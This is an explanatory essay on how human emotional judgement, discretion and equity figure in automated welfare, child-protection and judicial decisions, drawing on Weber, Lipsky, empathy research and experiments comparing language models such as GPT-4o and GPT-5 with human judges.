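# Human Emotional Judgement in Automated Social Decisions: How Review Can Be Designed and How It Fails

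## What does it mean for people to supply the emotional judgement in an automated system?

Automated social management is the use of software to score, sort or decide cases about people's benefits, families, liberty, work or care. Some systems decide cases alone, while others give a score or recommendation to an official, who then decides. A common reason for keeping the official is that a person can recognise hardship and make an exception, while a program applies the rules its designers gave it.

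Benefits administration is the most familiar setting for automated social decisions. Ranchordás (2022) points out in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that most Western countries have automated much of it, both to check eligibility and to detect fraud. A typical check compares the income a claimant declared with the income in tax records.

In child protection, the software usually advises. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers read each report of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send it for investigation. The county's software uses 460 pieces of administrative data to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. At the time of the study, that risk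 was 35 per cent for children who scored 20 and under 5 per cent for those who scored below 9. Only some teams saw the score, but caseworkers always made the decision. Bail works in much the same way, with a judge deciding whether a defendant goes free before trial, sometimes with a forecast of reoffending.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists recruitment among the uses of automated decisions. It also describes a Polish system that used data such as age, education and work history to sort job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. The category determined how much help each person got.

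Suppose a woman receives a means-tested benefit, which an agency pays only to people whose income is below a limit. Her father dies. Over nine days, relatives, neighbours and his old colleagues send twenty-six payments to her bank account for his funeral, and a week later she pays nearly all of the money to the undertaker. The agency's software checks her account, counts the payments as income, finds the total above the limit and refuses her the benefit.

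The software has added correctly, but whether the refusal is also correct in law depends on the rules. If they exclude gifts for a funeral from income, the refusal is a mistake, and a careful clerk could correct it without feeling anything. If they count every deposit, the refusal follows the rule but is still unjust to her. Correcting it then takes both discretion, which is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case, and equity, which means departing from a general rule because applying it to this case would be unjust. A caseworker may see exactly the same information on screen in either situation.

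### Noticing, caring and changing the outcome

Emotional judgement means drawing on compassion, indignation, or a sense of another person's distress to decide what a case calls for. It requires someone to notice the distress, care about it, and let it change the outcome.

In the funeral case, noticing might mean seeing that twenty-six small payments arrived within days of each other, several with the dead man's name in the reference line, or hearing the woman's voice on the telephone. Caring makes a caseworker put the next file aside and ring her. Changing the outcome means asking for the undertaker's invoice and reversing the refusal, or applying a hardship exception if the rules contain one.

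An official can manage one of these without the others. A clerk who has read hundreds of such files may recognise a bereavement at once and feel nothing. Another may be upset about it all afternoon and still send the refusal because the program offers no other option. *Automated Discretion*, by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, opens with Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which an assessment finds an elderly carpenter fit for work after a heart attack, although his doctor forbids him to return. His case managers, who must follow pre-programmed decision systems, are described in the chapter as "unwilling and unable to empathize with him". The film isn't evidence about real offices, but the phrase combines two problems that need different remedies. Better training might help a caseworker who is unwilling, but it does little for one who is unable, because the obstacle there is the system.

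Legal scholars often use a narrower concept. Ranchordás defines empathy in administration as the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from multiple perspectives, and she treats it as a way of thinking more than a feeling. She wants authorities to forgive honest mistakes in limited circumstances, but she rejects regular exceptions and "individualized justice". By this definition, an official could perhaps show empathy while feeling little. Emotional judgement is broader because it includes caring about the person and can lead to an exception for them alone, which also makes it more open to accusations of favouritism.

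### Weber: administration without regard for persons

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described a form of administration that gains its strength by excluding feeling. In *Bureaucracy*, a part of his *Economy and Society*, officials train for their posts, work from written files and conduct business by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". In his account, bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more completely it removes love, hatred and everything else that can't be calculated.

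Weber was comparing the modern office with rule by grace and favour, in which a petitioner's fate depended on a lord's sympathy. Without that comparison, his description can sound cruel. He linked the impersonal office to the demand for equality before the law and to a horror of privilege. The bereaved woman stands to gain from this impersonality, because her benefit should not depend on whether a clerk likes her or thinks her family spends too much on funerals.

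Weber remarked in passing that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case as its individual character requires, but did not pursue the point. He also thought that formal equality did not serve people without property, who wanted justice to even out their chances in life and would therefore come into conflict with cool, rule-bound administration. Some of his contemporaries described the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and issues a verdict at the bottom. Weber reported that people angrily rejected this picture, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come close to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), he was describing a type, and the use of *Weberian bureaucracy* as a name for traditional bureaucracy owes more to his readers than to him.

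One part of Weber's account leaves room for compassion. He held that even where officials have freedom to act, each bureaucratic act rests on reasons that others can debate, either a rule or a weighing of ends and means. A caseworker's pity is not such a reason, but it may well prompt the caseworker to look for one, such as an invoice showing that the money went to the undertaker within a week. A second official can check the invoice without sharing the pity.

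### Lipsky: the official at the counter

Weber's ideal fits poorly with the work of people who meet the public. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. He argued that their individual decisions together become the agency's policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

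Lipsky gives several reasons why discretion survives every attempt to remove it. Rules do not eliminate it. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently. Many situations are also too complicated for a set procedure. The work itself calls for "sensitive observation and judgment", because the public wants impartial agencies but also "compassion for special circumstances" and some flexibility in dealing with them. Observation, compassion and flexibility are very close to noticing, caring and changing the outcome. A less flattering reason is that discretion supports the workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the workers.

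Lipsky thought officials with discretion could still treat people badly. Heavy caseloads force them to handle people in batches, and at worst they fall into favouritism and stereotyping. In one of his examples, a prison guard files a damaging report on an inmate for "silent insolence", meaning a dirty look. The same discretion that lets one caseworker help a bereaved woman lets another punish a claimant for her manner. Lipsky therefore expected reformers to keep alternating between limiting discretion and restoring it.

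In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". By 2002 large welfare agencies were well on the way to doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described websites replacing window clerks and expert systems taking over from case managers, until algorithms and digital decision trees settled nearly every decision in advance. In the funeral case, this means that whoever wrote the program's definition of income has already decided the matter for every bereaved claimant, probably without thinking of funerals. It also means that nobody at the agency meets the woman. Lipsky had speculated that constant contact with clients left even hardened workers with some sense of how much need the agency failed to meet, and a caseworker who sees only a list of exceptions no longer has that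 contact.

### Dividing the work

The usual proposal for bringing compassion back is to have software handle most cases, treating like cases alike, and leave hardship and exceptions to people. An office with too few staff cannot give every claimant a hearing, but if software clears the simple claims, caseworkers have more time for the hard ones. Eiermann and colleagues note that officials who adopt risk scores also hope to remove personal bias and direct scarce resources better.

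Schools tried something similar long before the present systems. Lipsky recalls programmed learning materials that were meant to free teachers for intensive work with some pupils. Critics later faulted the materials because pupils lost the teacher's feedback and learning became regimented. Teachers had apparently been giving pupils some of their personal attention through the routine work.

The EDPS calls this division a trap and labels it "MABA-MABA", engineers' shorthand for "men are better at, machines are better at". It argues that the two halves seldom fit together neatly. People may struggle to interpret a system's output or hesitate to reject it, while the system lacks the context to adapt to their judgement. In a related observation from 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that automation tends to leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks, the ones that designers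 could not automate.

An automated system may also fail to spot the exceptions that need a person's judgement. The EDPS suggests that an automated welfare system should alert a person, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with a claimant's declaration or when there is undocumented hardship. Software can compare two records, but undocumented hardship is by definition missing from the documents. The program that added up the funeral payments has no basis for flagging its total as uncertain, because both the deposits and the limit are clear. A design that hands over only uncertain cases would therefore miss her case. The EDPS also warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for passing the case to a person.

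People are responsible for caring and deciding, but they rely on software to identify many of the cases that need their attention. If the software fails to flag a case that involves a funeral, even a very compassionate caseworker can't take it into account, because they never see the file.

### In, on and over the loop

In human review, a person examines an automated decision or recommendation and has the power to change it. An override is a reviewer's choice to depart from what the system decided or recommended. The reviewer's position in the process affects how much they can notice and how soon an override can help. People usually describe these positions in terms of a loop.

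*Humanwashing* (2026) traces the word "loop" to engineering drawings of control circuits, in which a sensor and a moving part form a loop that designers can extend to include a human operator. Information about the result travels back round the circuit. The paper objects to borrowing the term because decision systems ordinarily have no such return path. After the bereaved woman receives the refusal, the software gets no information about her unpaid bills unless she complains.

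The term is still in use, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make it more precise by asking what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. If the agency requires a caseworker to approve every refusal and the caseworker is away, the woman is not refused, though she may also get no money while her file is pending. When a person is on the loop, the system issues decisions by default and the person can stop or alter them, so the refusal goes out even if the caseworker is away.

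An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts only with a person's approval one step below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the person a different kind of role. They also count anyone who must sign off as "in the loop", however routine the sign-off has become, so the label doesn't show whether that person read the file. Whether the law treats the result as a human decision is a separate question.

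A person over the loop handles no individual cases, but sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its overall results. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* call a similar role "human-in-command" and list it alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. Baum and Laux classify periodic review and limits set in advance as further ways of being on the loop, but stress that both act on the process and cannot alter a decision that has already taken effect. A manager who studies the quarter's refusals might see a cluster of claimants with many small deposits, ask why, and have the definition of income rewritten. That would help the next bereaved family, but somebody would still need to reopen the case of the woman whose father died in the spring.

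One organisation can fill all these positions at once, and which to use is a design decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from radiology. Only the radiologist looks at a particular patient's scan, and a radiologist who thinks the software has misread it overrides that result. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many results, and a governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients.

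## What does human feeling add to a decision, and what does it distort?

People defend keeping human feeling in automated decisions for different reasons. Some think it reveals facts or makes just exceptions possible. Others think claimants deserve a hearing, or a judge who could one day be in their position. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since a caseworker may listen patiently and still misread the case.

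### Facts that no field records

In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), the philosopher Lawrence Blum describes two seated subway passengers and a woman standing near them with full shopping bags. One passenger notices that she is uncomfortable, while the other can see her just as well but doesn't notice. A principle about helping people is useless to the second passenger because he hasn't seen that anyone needs help. Blum thinks concern for others is part of what makes people notice.

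Concern for a claimant can help a caseworker notice problems that a benefits file doesn't record. If a claimant hesitates over every long word when she reads the agency's letter aloud on the telephone, a caseworker who cares how she is coping may guess that she never understood the form. Ranchordás counts low literacy, undocumented disability and tragic life events among the things that make citizens vulnerable in dealing with government, and an agency may hold no record of any of them. She also cites legal scholars who think that good judging requires empathy, including Thomas Colby, who argues that judges must understand the burdens on all the parties to apply legal doctrine competently.

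People read each other badly. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which some participants tried to put themselves in another person's position before judging what that person thought, felt or preferred. This did not make them more accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An official who trusts a tearful voice, or distrusts a flat one, probably does little better than chance.

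Software may also detect distress that people miss. The US Veterans Administration adopted a system that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide. Coglianese's *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* quotes a psychiatrist at the agency, who said that trained experts were no good at identifying them. Such a system can help only if the agency already holds data that correlate with the risk. Where it holds none, a caseworker's unease still has some advantage over software, but mainly as a reason to ring the claimant and ask, because her answer is better evidence than the caseworker's impression.

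### Equity and honest mistakes

Aristotle gave the classic argument for departing from a rule. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observes that every law uses general terms, while some cases fit no general statement. He attributes this to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the legislator. In such cases equity corrects the law, and the judge applies it by asking what the legislator would have said if he had been present. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. In the *Rhetoric* he adds that equity pardons human weakness and distinguishes errors and misfortunes from crimes.

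Ranchordás makes forgiving errors part of what she calls administrative empathy, which requires public authorities to gather several perspectives on what citizens need and to keep their dealings with them meaningful and inclusive. This duty begins before any decision, when an agency chooses whether to automate a service and how to design its forms. After a decision has gone against someone, the authority, or under stricter conditions a court, must collect information that the automated system ignored or that the citizen failed to supply because she could not use the website. Ranchordás thinks forgiving such failures promotes equal treatment, because a system that tolerates no mistakes does the most harm to the people most likely to make them.

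Brenner Fissell, whom Ranchordás cites as a critic of judicial empathy, objects that when judges let feelings enter their decisions, those feelings become a new source of law that voters never authorised. Fissell argues that this brings in considerations particular to the judge, often elitist ones, and makes results inconsistent.

Coglianese describes how inconsistent human adjudicators can be, citing a study of the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security office. The study found that they granted disability benefits at very different rates, although the agency sharply disputed parts of it. Differences in compassion may explain the gap, but so may differences in how strictly the judges read medical evidence. Either way, a claimant's prospects may depend on who hears the case.

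Aristotle's test partly answers Fissell's objection. A judge who asks what the legislature would have wanted for funeral gifts must give an answer that covers everyone who receives them. The objection still applies to a judge who makes an exception for one bereaved woman but could not explain why the next should be refused the same exception.

### Being heard

Coglianese expects responsible automation to make government more accurate and perhaps fairer, but he thinks claimants could still lose contact with officials who listen and show concern. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave certain welfare recipients the right to an oral hearing before the state ended their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court defined due process as a balance between the private interest at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the burden on government. Automated systems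 should pass this test easily, because they are expected to make fewer errors at lower cost. Coglianese objects that the test leaves out listening and concern. He points to research on procedural justice, which finds that how officials treat people affects whether those people regard the outcome as legitimate.

He proposes a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision. Many human decisions show no empathy, and requiring a person to decide could preserve all the flaws of human judgement for the sake of one virtue. Where the interest at stake is important enough, courts could require the agency to offer help and contact with a person, even if software decides the case. Sometimes that person might also show mercy and override the result.

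This proposal's weak point is that it separates listening from deciding. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students worked towards a target set by an experimenter. Some gave their opinion before the decision, some gave it when it could no longer change anything, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late judged it fairer than those who had no say did.

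The result supports Coglianese, because people evidently value a hearing for more than its effect on the outcome. It also suggests that an agency could win goodwill cheaply by employing sympathetic listeners who have no power to change decisions. The bereaved woman might feel better after telling one of them about her father, but she still would not receive the benefit.

Coglianese worries that exceptions might become so common that the rules lose their force. As one safeguard, he suggests that officials could override the system out of mercy only when its reported confidence is low. That would exclude the funeral case, where the program's calculation involved no uncertainty.

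### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds that would hold even if machines judged better. They think it matters whether the person who passes judgement is vulnerable to judgement in turn, a condition they call role-reversibility. They would therefore accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who votes to convict a defendant of theft could one day face the same charge. When citizens judge each other under that condition, they take part in governing themselves.

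In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) apply role-reversibility to mercy, which goes further than equity because it spares someone whom the rule rightly condemns. They argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy, that role-reversibility facilitates it, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They call their reason deontic, meaning that it rests on the moral character of the act whatever the consequences, so figures on accuracy cannot refute it.

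Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the argument's basic premise. He accepts that democratic government needs role-reversibility while people are judging, but only because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, the purpose may be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they would never have to bear. Shared risk is then a useful check on human judges, who may have privileges to protect, but a machine has no such privileges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi still opposes AI judges on other grounds in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).

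The role-reversibility argument also applies poorly to some human decision-makers. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, but a professional judge with a secure income is unlikely ever to spend months in jail for lack of bail money. A benefits caseworker on a low wage may be in a position much closer to the claimant's. If the argument is sound, it supports some reviewers more than others, and it may favour recruiting people who have claimed benefits themselves.

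### Empathy and the waiting list

The best-known evidence that empathy distorts decisions is *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995). Sixty students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The researchers, who had invented both the girl and the charity, asked half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how she felt. The students could then move Sheri into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children the charity had ranked above her. Of those who imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those who listened objectively.

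In a companion experiment, students assigned two other people to a pleasant or an unpleasant task. Those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person. The students who favoured someone did so even though they agreed with the other participants that it was less fair and less moral.

Donors may respond to a single person in a similar way. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants five dollars for filling in a survey and invited them to give some of it to a charity. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Participants who read about Rokia and also saw the statistics gave $1.43 on average.

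This effect now looks much less certain than Batson's waiting list made it seem. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined earlier studies and found only a small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to reproduce the Rokia result and found no effect, though they asked about hypothetical donations, not real ones. They suggest that people may simply be insensitive to the number of victims.

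Batson's experiment resembles a benefits office more closely than a charity appeal does, because the students were allocating places in a queue. A caseworker who spends the afternoon on one moving case has less time for the others, and those claimants are not there to object. However, the experiment was small, and the students had no training, written criteria or supervisor. These safeguards might reduce the partiality, but the experiment does not show by how much.

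### The judges before lunch

A decision-maker's condition can also affect a decision when it has nothing to do with the person in the case. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges took two food breaks a day. At the start of each session, they ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The researchers thought that a long series of decisions tired the judges, who then refused requests because that was easier.

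The order of the cases is another possible explanation. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually left prisoners without lawyers until last. Prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and those with lawyers 35 per cent. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled for representation.

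Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, also pointed out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short refusals, even if nobody is hungry. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect.

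The study is therefore weak evidence that hunger determines parole decisions. We could learn little about compassion from it in any case, because the researchers measured the timing of rulings and not the judges' feelings towards prisoners.

### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses Batson's experiment to argue that empathy, which he defines as feeling what another person feels, is a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one sufferer and leaves the rest in the dark. He argues that it also favours people who resemble us, is insensitive to how many people are affected, and can turn sympathy for a victim into cruelty towards whoever is blamed. Bloom would replace it with compassion, meaning concern for people's welfare without sharing their distress, guided by reasoning about costs and benefits. An official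 following this model would care whether the bereaved woman could pay her rent, and would also consider how an exception for funerals would affect other claimants.

Research on training partly supports Bloom. In *Differential Pattern of Functional Brain Plasticity after Compassion and Empathy Training* (2014), Klimecki, Singer and colleagues showed participants films of people suffering. Training in empathy made the participants feel worse, and later training in compassion reversed this. The difference could affect how long a caseworker stays in a job that involves reading about hardship all day.

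Bloom's use of Batson is problematic because Batson measured empathy by asking people how sympathetic, compassionate or tender they felt, which is close to what Bloom calls compassion. If warm concern was enough to move Sheri up the list, replacing empathy with compassion will not remove the partiality, so protection against it has to come from the reasoning.

Others reply that Bloom treats empathy's limits as more fixed than they are. Jamil Zaki (2014), in *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, argues that people seek or avoid empathy according to their motives, such as sparing themselves pain or staying close to their group. If so, an institution could widen its staff's empathy by changing what they have reason to attend to. Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2022), in *Caring Is Costly*, found that people often avoid compassion, Bloom's alternative to empathy, because it takes mental effort. A tired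 official might therefore neglect it too. An official reasoning about costs and benefits must also notice hardships before she can weigh them.

### Kind words from a machine

If a hearing is valuable mainly because of how it feels to the claimant, a machine might be able to provide it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write sympathetic replies that many readers prefer to human ones. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a comparison of answers to medical questions from an online forum. Medical professionals who did not know who had written the answers preferred the AI's to the physician's in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases.

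People tend to value an empathic reply less when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies. The researchers attributed some replies to a person and others to AI. Participants rated the replies attributed to a person as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected the person had used AI.

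According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary of the research, the label made almost no difference for replies that showed understanding of the participant's emotions, but it did matter for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Many participants also chose to wait for a person's reply rather than get an AI reply immediately, and some waited just to have a person read their account without replying.

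Other experiments separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of who readers believe wrote it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants read answers by physicians and by a chatbot, some labelled correctly and some falsely. The chatbot's answers scored 3.25 for empathy on average and the physicians' 2.60, but both scored higher when participants believed a physician had written them. Participants gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers falsely labelled as a physician's, which is a problem for any agency that promises honest communication.

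People may feel equally heard by AI and human responders when both are correctly labelled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier study that found this.

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a reply from a human and one from an AI. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at a parent's house to find that their father had died, then picked a card from a "human" or an "AI" deck and received a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants chose a human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

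On a seven-point scale, the AI's lead was nearly a full point over replies written by undergraduate research assistants and about a fifth of a point over a selected set of human replies, some by trained crisis responders. For events from participants' own lives, the lead was about a quarter of a point. Participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort. But all the human writers were strangers, so the results may not hold for a caseworker the claimant knows.

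*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, concludes that people rate text as less empathic when they believe it comes from AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports no such penalty. Its participants preferred AI-written relationship advice whether the label named a person or an AI. However, 288 participants (31 per cent) failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

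Almost all the participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought that it chiefly lacked the resonance and care of human empathy. They did not dismiss everything the chatbot offered, however. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* makes the stricter philosophical argument that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition from a clinician, which a chatbot can imitate but not give.

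These studies mostly concern comfort, and the responders had no power over the participants' income or liberty. A benefits claimant needs someone to act on the claim. If software added a sympathetic paragraph to the bereaved woman's refusal letter, the agency would still be counting the funeral money as income. The letter might even discourage her from appealing, although none of these experiments tested that. A language model's ability to express sympathy also doesn't show whether it could exercise equity itself.

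### Noticing and deciding

Aristotle defended equity, which he compared to a builder's lead ruler that bends to fit the stone and can be checked against it by anyone. He also warned against a different use of feeling, moving a judge to anger, envy or pity, which he compared to warping a ruler before using it. Seneca's *On Mercy* similarly distinguishes pity, which looks at a person's plight and ignores its cause, from mercy, which goes together with reason.

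Feelings can lead an official to facts that justify a decision, but they can also change the decision by themselves. Suppose a caseworker pities a bereaved woman who has been refused, which leads her to find an undertaker's invoice and reverse the refusal. The next day she rings a man who has also been refused and has the same kind of payments and invoice. He is curt with her, and she lets his refusal stand. The two cases differ only in how she felt, so her feelings determined the outcomes.

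Mercy is harder to fit into this scheme, because a merciful official may not be able to point to an overlooked fact. She can still ask herself whether she would spare a less likeable person with the same history. If she would not, she is doing this person a favour, and Fissell's objection applies.

Even when feeling is used only to notice cases, it still favors some people over others. All the students in Batson's experiment heard Sheri's voice but not the other children's, and a third of those who listened objectively still moved her up the list. In a benefits office, claimants who explain themselves well, or who remind the caseworker of her own family, are more likely to get the telephone call that brings out the facts. An agency can reduce this unfairness by looking for similar cases whenever one moves someone. After reversing the woman's refusal, staff could search recent refusals for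 the same pattern of deposits. Software is good at that kind of search and would find the curt man's file as easily as anyone else's.

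## Can AI systems balance rules and mercy themselves?

The software that refused the bereaved woman could only add up deposits and compare the total with a limit. A large language model can also read the undertaker's invoice and a letter about her father alongside her bank statement, and an official can tell it in ordinary English to consider hardship. To find out whether it would then make an exception, researchers have given language models cases already given to human judges.

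### The war-crimes appeal

The first of these tests reused an experiment on judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, using briefs that the researchers had written around one point of law. The researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question. Each judge saw only one version.

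Judges upheld the lower court at rates that differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Students in the same experiment had also followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

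Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in other attempts, told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and the two researchers edited. The model's answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

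The sample of human judges in this comparison is small. Posner and Saran count 31 judges and Spamann and Klöhn report 32 in their abstract, so only about eight judges decided each version. Spamann and Klöhn also made the precedent weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law, and GPT-4o may have given it too much.

Posner later offered an explanation for the model's behaviour in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that language models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. The war-crimes experiment supports him on this point, since those judges' written reasons would give a model trained on them no evidence that the defendant's character affected anyone.

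### A perfect score in a car-accident case

Posner and Saran's next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5. It repeated an experiment from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to choose which state's law applied when two people who lived in one state had an accident in another.

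Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming and others in South Dakota. As the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

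GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* also gives the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tested:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
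| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In the percentages, every departure from the researchers' reading of the law counts as an error, but legal standards are meant to leave judges some freedom. Judges who look inconsistent may be trying to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. Posner and Saran had already argued in their first paper that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", a passage that Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes. GPT-4o had decided much as the law students did, so anyone who thinks it judged better than the professional judges must think the students did too. Posner made the same point in April when he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

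This argument has a gap, because experienced judges may be better than students overall but not in the respect the experiment measured. It is also unclear whether the judges in the war-crimes appeal were avoiding an injustice. They treated two defendants differently on the same legal question without mentioning the difference in their reasons.

The car-accident case gives even less support to the idea that judges depart from the law out of mercy. Klerman and Spamann found no sign that judges favoured the more sympathetic party, and GPT-5 did not favour that party either. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule, and that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both. Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally made factual or legal mistakes. Many of the 48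 per cent of decisions that departed from the law probably came from ordinary error or habit.

GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it can apply a technical legal doctrine more reliably than busy judges in a 50-minute exercise. We can't infer from it how the model would treat a claimant harmed by the correct rule, because choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law involves no such conflict. The original paper had also been public for three years when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have learned about the experiment in training.

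### Law or justice, on instruction

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied that conflict. They ran six experiments with short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases, as did laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

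People weighed the rule against the circumstances, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons, and when told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Neither setting would serve a benefits office well. A model told to follow the law would presumably refuse the bereaved woman and everyone else whose funeral gifts put them over the limit. A model told the opposite might pay her, but it might also pay a man with a sad story and an income far above what the legislature intended to allow. Equity requires a decision-maker to consider both the rule and its purpose when making an exception.

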